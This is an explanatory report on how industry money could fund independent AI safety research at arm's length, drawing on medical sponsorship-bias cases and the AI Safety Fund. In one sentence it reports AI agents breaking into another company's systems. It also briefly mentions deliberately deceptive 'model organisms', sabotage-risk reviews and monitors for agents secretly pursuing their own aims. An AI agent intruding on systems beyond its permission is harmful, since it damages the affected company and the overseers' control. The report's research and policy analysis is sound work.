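# Arm's-length mechanisms for channelling industry money into independent AI safety research

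## AI safety research and who pays for it

In an arm's-length mechanism, a funder pays for research but does not decide who gets the money, what they study or what they publish. Car makers, tobacco companies, oil companies, brewers and gambling firms have all funded research through arrangements meant to work this way, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a law or court settlement required it. Artificial intelligence is a newer case. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have the money to fund independent research on the safety of those systems, but they also have an interest in its findings.

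### What AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that nobody intended. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) similarly describes the technical core of the field, which it calls safe AI development, as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. More broadly, the field also includes work on systems already in use and on the companies that run them.

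Much of the research is testing. Before a company releases a new model (the trained program at the core of an AI system), testers try to find out whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have run tests before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the testers found safety problems, which the developers then dealt with.

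Other researchers study how models come to misbehave. One method is to deliberately create a simple deceptive model and test remedies on it, much as a biologist gives a mouse a disease to test a drug. Such models are called "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. In another method, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to translate the numbers inside a trained model into concepts people can understand, so that they don't have to rely only on the model's answers.

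Checking developers' safety claims is a newer line of work. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits of a frontier AI company, though at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it began to bring METR and three other groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) inside the company to assess whether its models behave as intended and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

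Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train frontier systems from scratch or significantly extend what they can do. A firm that only builds products on someone else's model is not one. Brundage and colleagues call a general-purpose model or system "frontier" if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Because this threshold rises as the best systems improve, a company that stopped improving its models could drop out of the category in about a year.

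### Where the money comes from

Developers do much of the research themselves. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. Of these papers, 39 percent were about better ways of training models on human feedback and 24 percent were about mechanistic interpretability. Only one dealt with model organisms, and none dealt with risks from interactions between AI systems.

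They then asked whether research on each topic could improve a company's reputation, ease compliance with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Companies had much less to gain from work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems and attempts to build systems that are safe by design, and the three researchers expected slow progress there unless governments, philanthropists or universities stepped in. The count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished company research, so its percentages are a poor guide to who studies what today. The reasoning about incentives has held up better. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because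 the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit.

In-house researchers also work for managers who have a product to ship. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a release is on time.

Developers give little directly to outside researchers relative to their means. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, the company's own platform. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings. That is a real concession, though OpenAI still chose the subject, the recipient and the amount. Four large companies also back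 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a pool of just over $10 million.

Much larger sums are coming from Anthropic, but probably not for safety research. If its stockholders approve, the company will put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November 2026 stock-market listing. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the funder and the intermediary will not be at arm's length. Its example of what the fund might address is AI's effect on jobs.

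Philanthropy funds much of the field outside the companies. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, puts donations for AI safety at around $9 million in 2017. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. The guide's best guess is that philanthropic spending on AI safety totalled under $5 billion up to the middle of 2026. These figures cover training programmes and policy campaigns as well as research. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

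Grant money can give safety researchers a good deal of independence from developers. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI called in outside analysts, including the non-profit Redwood Research. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

The money is also concentrated. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of AI safety funding through 2024, and most of what Coefficient gives comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they also advise dozens of other funders, so researchers who fail to persuade them may have few other funders to approach. Private donors can also change their minds. The couple's foundation,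 Good Ventures, has already stopped funding some causes that Coefficient used to support.

Some donors' wealth is tied to the AI developers themselves. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) notes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The next wave of donations has even closer links to the developers. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. One of the foundation's first three programmes is "AI resilience", meaning practical technical work on AI's risks and benefits.

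Nobody knows how much of this will reach safety researchers. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that projection covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors may well move faster than earlier donors, but he finds that few technology executives have ever given away most of their wealth. Grantmakers are also scarce, and those at Coefficient report that a staff shortage already limits how much they can give.

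Stan concludes from this that outside scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. Chen (2026) shares this worry in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* and asks how likely the leading developers are to lose 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. This is not a reliable forecast, but a crash of that size would hit many of the field's donors in the same month, leaving their grantees without other funders to turn to.

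Governments are the remaining source. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has substantially less. At recent exchange rates, the British budget is roughly a fifth of what Coefficient gave in 2025, and it pays largely for the institute's own work. Britain also funds outside teams through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the groups in its Safeguarded AI programme, which include specialists in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. Governments have no shareholders, but most of them, as Brundage and colleagues point out, struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary expertise and to match the companies' pace.

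The organisations that assess developers' models are small. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research perhaps 15 to 20, and the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation, including government institutes, a few hundred. Brundage and colleagues find that these organisations generally rely on a combination of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI developers. They warn that when an assessor competes for contracts from the company it assesses, its work can become rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They also trace the failures to catch fraud at Enron and Wirecard to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, an AI assessor funded by fees would find it hard to avoid the same dependence.

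The paper lists other funding options, including insurers, pools run by a regulator and an industry levy, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and similar groups, so they know the arrangements first-hand but would also benefit from larger and steadier funding.

### Why the source matters

AI companies have the most money to spend on safety research and the most to lose from a bad result. Coefficient's planned AI safety spending for 2026, the largest of any philanthropic funder, is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's valuation, although a valuation is not a research budget. A finding that a model can help make weapons, or that a safeguard does not work, may delay a product or invite regulation. This conflict of interest can affect research even if nobody falsifies anything, because a company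 can choose to fund the questions whose answers it can use.

Developers have reasons to want accurate safety research. Finding a flaw early costs less than a disaster, and one company's disaster can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power. But this interest is weakest where the research matters most to everyone else, because a company that acts on a worrying result bears the cost immediately, while the harm it avoids is uncertain, comes later and would mostly have fallen on other people.

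If researchers refused all company money, they would depend on one dominant foundation, on donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI share prices, and on public budgets that are modest so far. The companies that create the risk would also not have to pay to study it. The alternative is to accept the money and limit the funder's influence. A funder can shape research at five points, from the choice of questions to the decision whether to fund the work again, and the mechanisms below differ in how many of these they remove from the funder's control.

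### The devices

Most of these mechanisms rely on an intermediary, a body that stands between funder and researcher and awards the money. They are listed from those that leave the funder the most discretion to those that leave it the least. At the start of the list, a company gives by choice and can stop giving. By the end, it has either given up the money permanently or is legally required to pay. The order is rough because the terms of a particular contract can matter more than the type of mechanism.

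- Blind funding keeps the researcher from knowing who paid, or the funder from knowing who received the money.
- A pooled fund mixes the money of several contributors and leaves one intermediary to award it.
- An industry-funded charity is a separate legal body, with its own trustees, that lives on a company's or a trade's donations and pays for research out of them.
- Under a university contract, a company pays for a research centre or programme on written terms about who picks the projects and who may publish.
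- A government science agency can take a company's money and award it through the same expert review that it uses for public funds.
- A joint institute draws its budget from both a regulator and the industry it regulates, and neither of them governs it.
- An endowment is a capital sum that a company hands over for good, so that the returns pay for the work.
- A statutory levy is a charge that the law makes companies in an industry pay, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose.

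## What it means for research to be independent of its funder

Research is independent of its funder to the extent that the funder does not control which questions researchers study (agenda), who gets the money (selection), how they do the work (conduct), what they publish (publication) and whether the funding continues (renewal). A company can give up some of these points of control and keep others, so independence comes in degrees.

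The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, give a similar list in *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a workshop summary. The list includes the scope of a research portfolio, the specific questions, the experimental design, the choice of lead investigator and the reporting of results. Grant renewal is not on that list, but it belongs with the others because a researcher who hopes for another grant may adjust the work without any instruction from the funder.

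### The five points of control

Medicine has examples of funder influence at each point, because companies have long paid for much medical research and some of their correspondence has become public.

The sugar industry's role in American dental research shows how companies can influence a research agenda. In the late 1960s the US National Institute of Dental Research was planning a programme to end tooth decay within a decade. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, traced the industry's response through 319 documents in the papers of a chemist who had advised its research foundation. The foundation knew that sugar damaged teeth, but in its 1950 annual report it stated its aim of controlling decay by methods other than eating less carbohydrate. It later helped fund research on a vaccine and on an enzyme to break up plaque. In 1969 it convened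 its own panel on tooth decay, which included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee, and then sent the institute a report. Kearns and colleagues compared the two documents line by line and found that 78 percent of the industry's report had gone into the institute's 1971 call for research, which left out work that could have hurt sugar sales.

The government paid for this programme, so the industry shaped the agenda without being the funder. The overlap in wording does not prove that the institute would otherwise have chosen differently, since its own scientists had already studied both the enzyme and a vaccine. But other research also suggests that companies influence research agendas. Alice Fabbri and her colleagues reviewed 36 articles on this influence, and the University of Sydney (2018) reported that 19 of them showed companies favouring research on things they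 could market. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's team, in which 40 percent of the projects that food companies sponsored dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed food.

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial illustrates influence over selection. It was meant to find out how one drink a day affects rates of heart disease and diabetes. Five alcohol companies put up about two thirds of its $100 million budget. They gave the money through a separate foundation to the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so on paper they had no say in who received it. But the institute's staff consulted the eventual lead investigator while writing the call for applications. A review reported by NIH (2018) concluded that the staff had effectively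 steered the funding to someone they had already picked. The companies had also discussed the trial with its future leaders before donating.

Emails from those discussions also show influence over conduct. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) reports that executives brought up the sample size, the choice of countries, whether to count breast cancer as an outcome and whether to exclude women with a family history of it. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Outside reviewers later found that the trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer, and that its main outcome left out heart failure. It could therefore have shown the benefits of drinking while missing the harms. NIH stopped the trial in June 2018, four months after it began.

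The researchers stand by their scientific decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that officials, researchers and companies together produced a biased design, because the officials and researchers had to convince the companies that it would serve company interests in order to raise the money. NIH responded with a principle that it must make the final decisions on trial design and analysis. This principle is sensible, but it would not stop officials from shaping a design in advance to attract a donor.

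A well-known case of control over publication concerns levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. Flint Laboratories, which made the leading brand, Synthroid, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three rivals. Both sides expected Synthroid to perform best. Dong's team gave 22 women each product in turn and found all four equivalent. The team estimated that switching to cheaper versions could save $356 million a year.

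Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent four years attacking the study, although two university investigations found only minor problems. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's paper, but under a contract she had signed in 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. In January 1995, less than two weeks before the paper was due to appear, the university told her that it would not defend her team if Boots sued, and she withdrew the paper. Company employees then published their own analysis of her data, with the opposite conclusion, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. *JAMA* printed Dong's paper in April 1997, after a newspaper exposé and pressure from the US drug regulator. In an accompanying editorial, *Thyroid Storm*, Rennie (1997) pointed out that the university already forbade such clauses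 in its own rules, but the university had no system for finding them in contracts.

Milder delays were common at the time. *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (Los Angeles Times, 1997) reported that nearly 20 percent of 2,167 surveyed researchers had held back a paper for at least six months. Their reasons ranged from patent applications to slowing the spread of unwelcome findings, but none described anything as bad as Dong's experience.

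Companies' influence through funding renewals is harder to document, because a company does not have to explain why it declines to fund someone again. At the National Academies workshop, Adrian Hernandez of Duke University described a very large drug trial he had helped run, completed in 2011. The drug had only mild benefits, and the sponsor then had little or no interest in paying for further analyses. This may have been an ordinary business decision, but researchers still learn from it which results bring more work. Hernandez also worried that researchers may choose questions to suit potential sponsors. Similarly, Rennie suspected that some of Dong's colleagues in San Francisco feared her stand would drive sponsors to "friendlier universities".

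### Honesty, disclosure, balance and trust

Research that depends on its funder can still be honest. Boots monitored Dong's study closely and could veto its publication, yet the work was sound. An independent researcher can also be careless or make up data. Nor do good methods show that a study is independent. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* notes that a funder can influence even a study with strong methods, through the framing of its question or incomplete reporting.

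Disclosure shows readers who paid for a study, but it doesn't change who makes the decisions about it. The public registry entry for the alcohol trial named only the government institute as sponsor, while the foundation's website listed the five companies. A complete entry would have been better for readers, but the trial would still have been likely to miss cancers.

Balance means combining funders whose interests conflict. David Michaels of George Washington University recommended this at the National Academies workshop, citing the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US environmental regulator and the car industry. Opposing funders may keep each other in check, but if each could veto publication, together they could block almost any finding.

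Public trust in research can be misplaced. The alcohol executives wanted the government institute to have a central role in their trial because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. An intermediary's reputation can make a study more credible even when the intermediary has failed to protect the study from its funder's influence.

### How much sponsorship shifts results

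The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review published by Cochrane, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). It brought together 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to support much of a conclusion.

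Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias lies in how authors describe what they found.

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Their search ended in 2015, and a later journal version uses the same search. A more basic problem is that companies may choose to test drugs they have good reason to believe in. Sponsored drugs would then do better even without any bias.

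Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitor without its maker's involvement. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average advantage of 0.35.

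Most of this effect seems to come from which trials get published. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and 90 percent of the effect, depending on how many of them there are. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4 percent, though with a wide margin of error. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits were changing around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

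For psychiatric drugs, then, protecting publication probably does more good than policing how researchers run a trial. But Oostrom's method deliberately excludes the choice of which drugs to compare. She also found that companies tend to pick weaker competitors, and any bias from that choice is in addition to the 49 percent.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. These figures don't adjust for differences between the drugs.

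Some studies find no clear effect of industry funding on results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of additives to infant formula. The conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 trials with industry funding and 7 of 11 with other declared funding, but the sample is so small that the gap could easily be chance. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) looked at long-term studies of drinkers. Those with possible industry funding found that alcohol protected against stroke and the others did not, but funding made no visible difference to findings on heart disease or overall mortality. Sponsorship bias is well established on average across medicine, but its size varies by field. Few AI safety studies are similar enough to drug trials for these percentages to apply.

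### Why disclosure does little

Researchers usually address a conflict of interest by declaring it. Sunita Sah of Cornell University, who studies the psychology of such declarations, told the National Academies workshop that readers often ignore them or discount the findings inconsistently. To adjust correctly, readers would need to know how far the conflict had shifted the conclusions, which a declaration does not show. Some physicians become less willing to prescribe a drug when they learn that a company funded the study, however rigorous the study was.

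Disclosure can also backfire. When people are busy or distracted, they may take a declared industry link as a sign of expertise and trust the adviser more. Others trust the adviser less but follow the advice anyway, because refusing would signal their distrust. Advisers may feel that disclosing the link has met their moral obligation. In Sah's research, disclosure made advice more biased in financial settings, where people expect advisers to look after themselves, and less biased in medicine, where the norm is to put the patient first.

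Much of this work concerns advisers and the people they advise, and specialists reading a technical paper may do better. Still, Sah thinks disclosure works best when it leads people to refuse conflicted money so that they have nothing to declare. She suggests that institutions could accept money from conflicted funders if researchers have no part in deciding where it comes from and don't know who the funders are. This goes well beyond disclosure because it takes those decisions away from the researchers.

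### Measuring renewal pressure

A research group's expected loss from displeasing a funder is roughly the funder's share of the group's budget multiplied by the rise in the chance of non-renewal after an unwelcome result. If a company provides 60 percent of the budget and an unwelcome result raises the chance of non-renewal from 10 to 40 percent, the expected loss is 0.60 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.18, or 18 percent of the budget.

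The calculation uses the rise of 30 points because the group faced the original 10 percent risk whatever it found. Two remedies follow from the calculation. The group can reduce its dependence on the company by finding other funders, or the company can commit to payments that don't depend on the results. Finding other funders helps less if they would all react the same way. Three AI developers that dislike the same finding put as much pressure on a group as one developer with their combined share.

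Nobody can know these probabilities exactly, and researchers act on their own estimates, which may be too pessimistic. An average can also understate the danger. A group that loses 60 percent of its money at once may have to close, so its staff may fear that far more than a guaranteed cut of 18 percent.

### The argument for arm's-length funding

The case for arm's-length funding has four premises, and each of them gives a test for a particular design.

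1. Funders with a stake in the findings influence research. The objection is that some fields, such as infant formula, show no clear effect.
2. They do so through identifiable points of control. The objection is that influence also spreads through friendships, career moves and shared assumptions.
3. Closing those points removes the influence. The objection is that agenda bias can survive separation, and AI researchers may still need a developer's permission to study its models.
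4. The money still flows after the funder loses control. The objection is that companies have pulled out of pooled funds, as Lisa Bero saw at two institutions.

The first premise has the strongest support, at least as a claim about averages. The second is mostly right, but the sugar industry's research foundation chose a former official of the NIH's grants office as its president, and no funding contract would have caught that. The third has had much less testing. Barbour, Rousseau and colleagues regard bias in agendas and reporting as consistently shown but still see a need for research into which policies reduce it. Oostrom's sponsorship effect fell after journals began to require registration, which is encouraging but concerns only one point of control.

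The third and fourth premises are also in tension when companies give by choice, because each power they surrender removes a reason to pay. One reason that remains is credibility, since a company that expects good findings benefits if outsiders believe them. A company that fears bad findings lacks this reason, and its products are probably the ones that most need independent study.

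## Blind funding and pooled funds

In a blind fund, an intermediary hides the donor from the researcher, the researcher from the donor, or both. This can take away a company's credit for the research as well as its control, so if companies stop paying for research once they lose control of it, the effect should be easy to see in blind funds.

### What blinding protects

Hiding the donor from the researcher protects the conduct and publication of a study. Researchers who don't know which company paid for their work can't adjust a design or conclusion to please it, and have no particular donor to feel grateful to. If the company doesn't know who the researchers are either, it can't favour its friends or drop its critics when grants are awarded or renewed. But companies tend to find out eventually, because researchers put their names on papers and thank the fund that paid, so a company that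 reads the papers can often work out where its money went.

Blinding does not stop a funder from setting the research agenda. If a soft-drink maker gives money for research on exercise, the money will go to research on exercise, however well the intermediary hides who funded whom.

A blind trust differs from a blind fund. A politician who owns shares may hand them to a trustee, who buys and sells without telling the politician what the trust holds. The politician still owns the assets but cannot favour them in office. A company that gives money through a blind fund no longer owns it, and the fund keeps secret who gave or received it.

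The law professor Christopher Robertson (2011) proposed a version for medicine in *The Money Blind*. Drug and device companies would keep paying for research, but through an intermediary, such as NIH, that blinds the money. He argues that disclosing conflicts of interest does too little. In an experiment he ran, disclosure helped laypeople only if they could also get advice from someone without a conflict. As he explains in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Conflicts of Interest* (2012), disclosure warns physicians not to rely too much on a study but leaves them without a better source. More public research money could provide one, but it is scarce, so he would use the industry's. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Unreliable Biomedical Science and a Solution* (2013), he adds that the intermediary would pool the funds.

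Robertson wanted medical journal editors to require blinding for industry-funded work. If they refused, he thought the US government could make it a condition of federal funding or impose it directly without violating the constitutional right to free speech. Journal editors have leverage over drug companies because the companies want their trials published in respected journals. AI developers publish much of their safety work on their own websites, so journal editors have no comparable leverage over them.

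His choice of NIH as the intermediary also calls for caution. NIH had the same role in the alcohol trial, where blinding would have had to start before the companies first talked to the trial's future leaders.

Blinding is also harder in AI than in medicine because there are only a few frontier AI developers, and a researcher who tests one company's model knows which company a bad result would upset, whoever paid for the test.

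### The thank-you notes

At the National Academies workshop, Sunita Sah described a hospital that set up a central research fund. Companies paid in, and the hospital's physicians applied for grants. After making an award, the hospital told the physician which company the money came from, and the physician had to write a thank-you note. Any protection the fund gave therefore ended once projects were selected, because the physician knew which company to please while running the study, writing it up and planning the next application.

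Sah said this weakened the independence of the research. The workshop summary gives no results from the hospital's studies, so the damage is an inference, but a good deal of psychological research supports it. Sah (2023), in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians' Relationships With Industry?*, explains that people who receive a gift feel obliged to help the giver. Physicians who take payments from drug companies are more likely than other physicians to prescribe those companies' drugs and to ask hospitals to stock particular drugs. Some of this may reflect which physicians the companies choose to pay. Sah also cites evidence that even a lunch or some stationery affects physicians' decisions. She suspects that small gifts can do more harm than large ones, because people who get a large gift notice the obligation and may try to correct for it.

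### Donors who leave

Lisa Bero, a professor at the University of Colorado who studies how corporate money biases research, was at two institutions that tried to pool company donations. Companies withdrew their funding from both. According to the workshop summary, they presumably left because nobody would recognise their contribution and they could no longer have any influence. This is a guess about motive, based on two unnamed institutions, but it matches the worry that voluntary donors give partly for recognition and influence, which blinding removes.

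A company's willingness to give through a blind fund depends on whether it mainly wants recognition or influence. A company that wants recognition can have it without any power over the research. Sah suggested that companies disclose how much they give to independent research and treat the figure as proof of their commitment. In a fund with several donors, each could take credit for the total it gave, and researchers still wouldn't know whose money had paid for their own grants. A company that wants influence will probably leave unless the law makes it pay, which is the purpose of a statutory levy.

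There is at least one sign that companies care about influence. Drug makers in Canada were prepared to use research money to defend their access to future prescribers. In the early 1990s, a residency programme at McMaster University restricted contact between its trainee physicians and drug companies. The trainees had agreed to the rules, which did not concern the conduct of research. Joel Lexchin, a Canadian drug-policy researcher, told the workshop that the association of brand-name drug makers responded by threatening to withdraw research funding.

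### Pooling the money

Pooling gives some of the benefit of blinding without the secrecy. Researchers may know every contributor's name, but the money is mixed, so no grant comes from any one of them.

Suppose four companies each provide a quarter of a fund, and one dislikes a result. With the 30-point rise in the chance of non-renewal used earlier, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 percent of the budget, compared with 30 percent under a sole funder. But if all four dislike the result, the expected loss is 30 percent again.

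The companies may also watch one another when deciding whether to leave. If each of the four has a 40 percent chance of leaving, the chance that the fund loses them all is less than 3 percent if they decide separately (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026), but 40 percent if they decide together.

A pool best protects research that divides its contributors. A study showing that one developer's model is easier to trick than its rivals' may please the other contributors. A study showing that nobody's safeguards work, or that the whole industry needs stricter rules, puts the entire fund at risk, and the public probably needs that research more.

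Pooling also shifts some of the pressure from the researcher to the intermediary. A member of the workshop audience asked whether pooled money makes a university, rather than individual researchers, beholden to companies. Sah saw a risk that universities would try to please certain sponsors to get more income later. Researchers might then feel pressure from their own administrators without any contact from a company.

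### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In October of that year they announced a pooled fund for outside researchers. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presents it partly as a way to keep the companies' promise to the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Four philanthropic partners joined them: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) put the whole initiative at $12 million. That figure combines company and philanthropic money, so it doesn't show how much the fund would lose if the companies left.

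The founders chose the Meridian Institute to run the fund. Meridian was a non-profit consultancy, founded in 1997, that worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. A committee of outside experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies advised it, so the companies had a voice in the fund from the start. The founders also said in their announcement that the fund would focus mainly on better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

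The first round, in 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls them "solicited grantees", meaning that the fund approached them rather than holding an open competition. The fund also paid only for research on models already in use. This ruled out work on unreleased models, where a worrying result could still delay a launch. The reason may be innocent, since outsiders can usually study a deployed model without special permission.

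The fund paid for research that could embarrass its contributors. With its support, the non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. A high score weakens a developer's claim that its model is safe. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test.

The intermediary, the Meridian Institute, then ran out of money. It announced on 12 May that it would wind down (Meridian Institute, 2025), though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and a harsh funding climate for American non-profits, and gave no reason connected with AI. The Forum then began managing the fund directly.

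This removed most of the separation between the companies and the choice of grantees. The Frontier Model Forum had previously described the fund as "administered independently". The Forum effectively belongs to its member companies. Their fees fund it and a board of their representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of them have policy or public affairs jobs. All four of the fund's corporate contributors therefore help oversee the body that awards their money. The remaining separation depends entirely on the judgement of the Forum's staff and reviewers.

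An arm's-length mechanism is supposed to avoid a close connection to its funders, but a copy of the AI Safety Fund's transition notice presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection could help researchers who need a developer's assistance, or help a fund identify urgent problems.

In November 2025 the Frontier Model Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in the second round. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports over 100 proposals and a "rigorous review process", but does not identify the reviewers. The call for proposals had closed in January, while Meridian was still in charge, so it is unclear how much of the selection the Forum did. The list of recipients shows no obvious favouritism. Apollo Research, for example, is working on monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims,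 and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

The two rounds come to about $9.2 million. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remainder, less than $3 million, on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks. If the Forum defines those bottlenecks, its members will have more say over both the agenda and selection than they had under Meridian.

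When the fund needed a new host, it moved to the funders' own association, without any company having to break a rule. A pooled fund can guard against this by naming an independent successor in its founding documents, or by paying its administrator enough to survive without other work.

### A common fund for assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier AI companies create a much larger pool, the AI Assessment Fund. The fund would select and pay the outside assessors who examine the companies' models, so no assessor would depend on fees from the developer it assessed.

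They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company and compare it with the audit fees of large listed American companies. A percentage contribution grows with the industry, and capital spending has risen a good deal since they wrote. But capital spending is an awkward base for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider may have little of its own.

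Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, an independent non-profit would run the fund and take advice from industry and civil society. They cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. They want the Frontier Model Forum to start the project and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. But Meridian had already announced its closure when they published the proposal in July 2025, so the plan would need a new administrator that the Forum does not control.

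To qualify, an assessor would need strong security and a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The fund would also keep a list of approved methods and update it as the technology changed. Industry, academics and non-profits would all have a say in these requirements. Including industry seems reasonable, since developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but it also lets companies influence selection without choosing assessors themselves. For example, a demanding security standard could exclude small assessors that have been difficult for developers in the past.

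The plan includes several protections that do not appear in the AI Safety Fund's public descriptions. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period with one company, as the auditors of listed British companies do. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie leave open who could impose sanctions on a company whose membership is voluntary.

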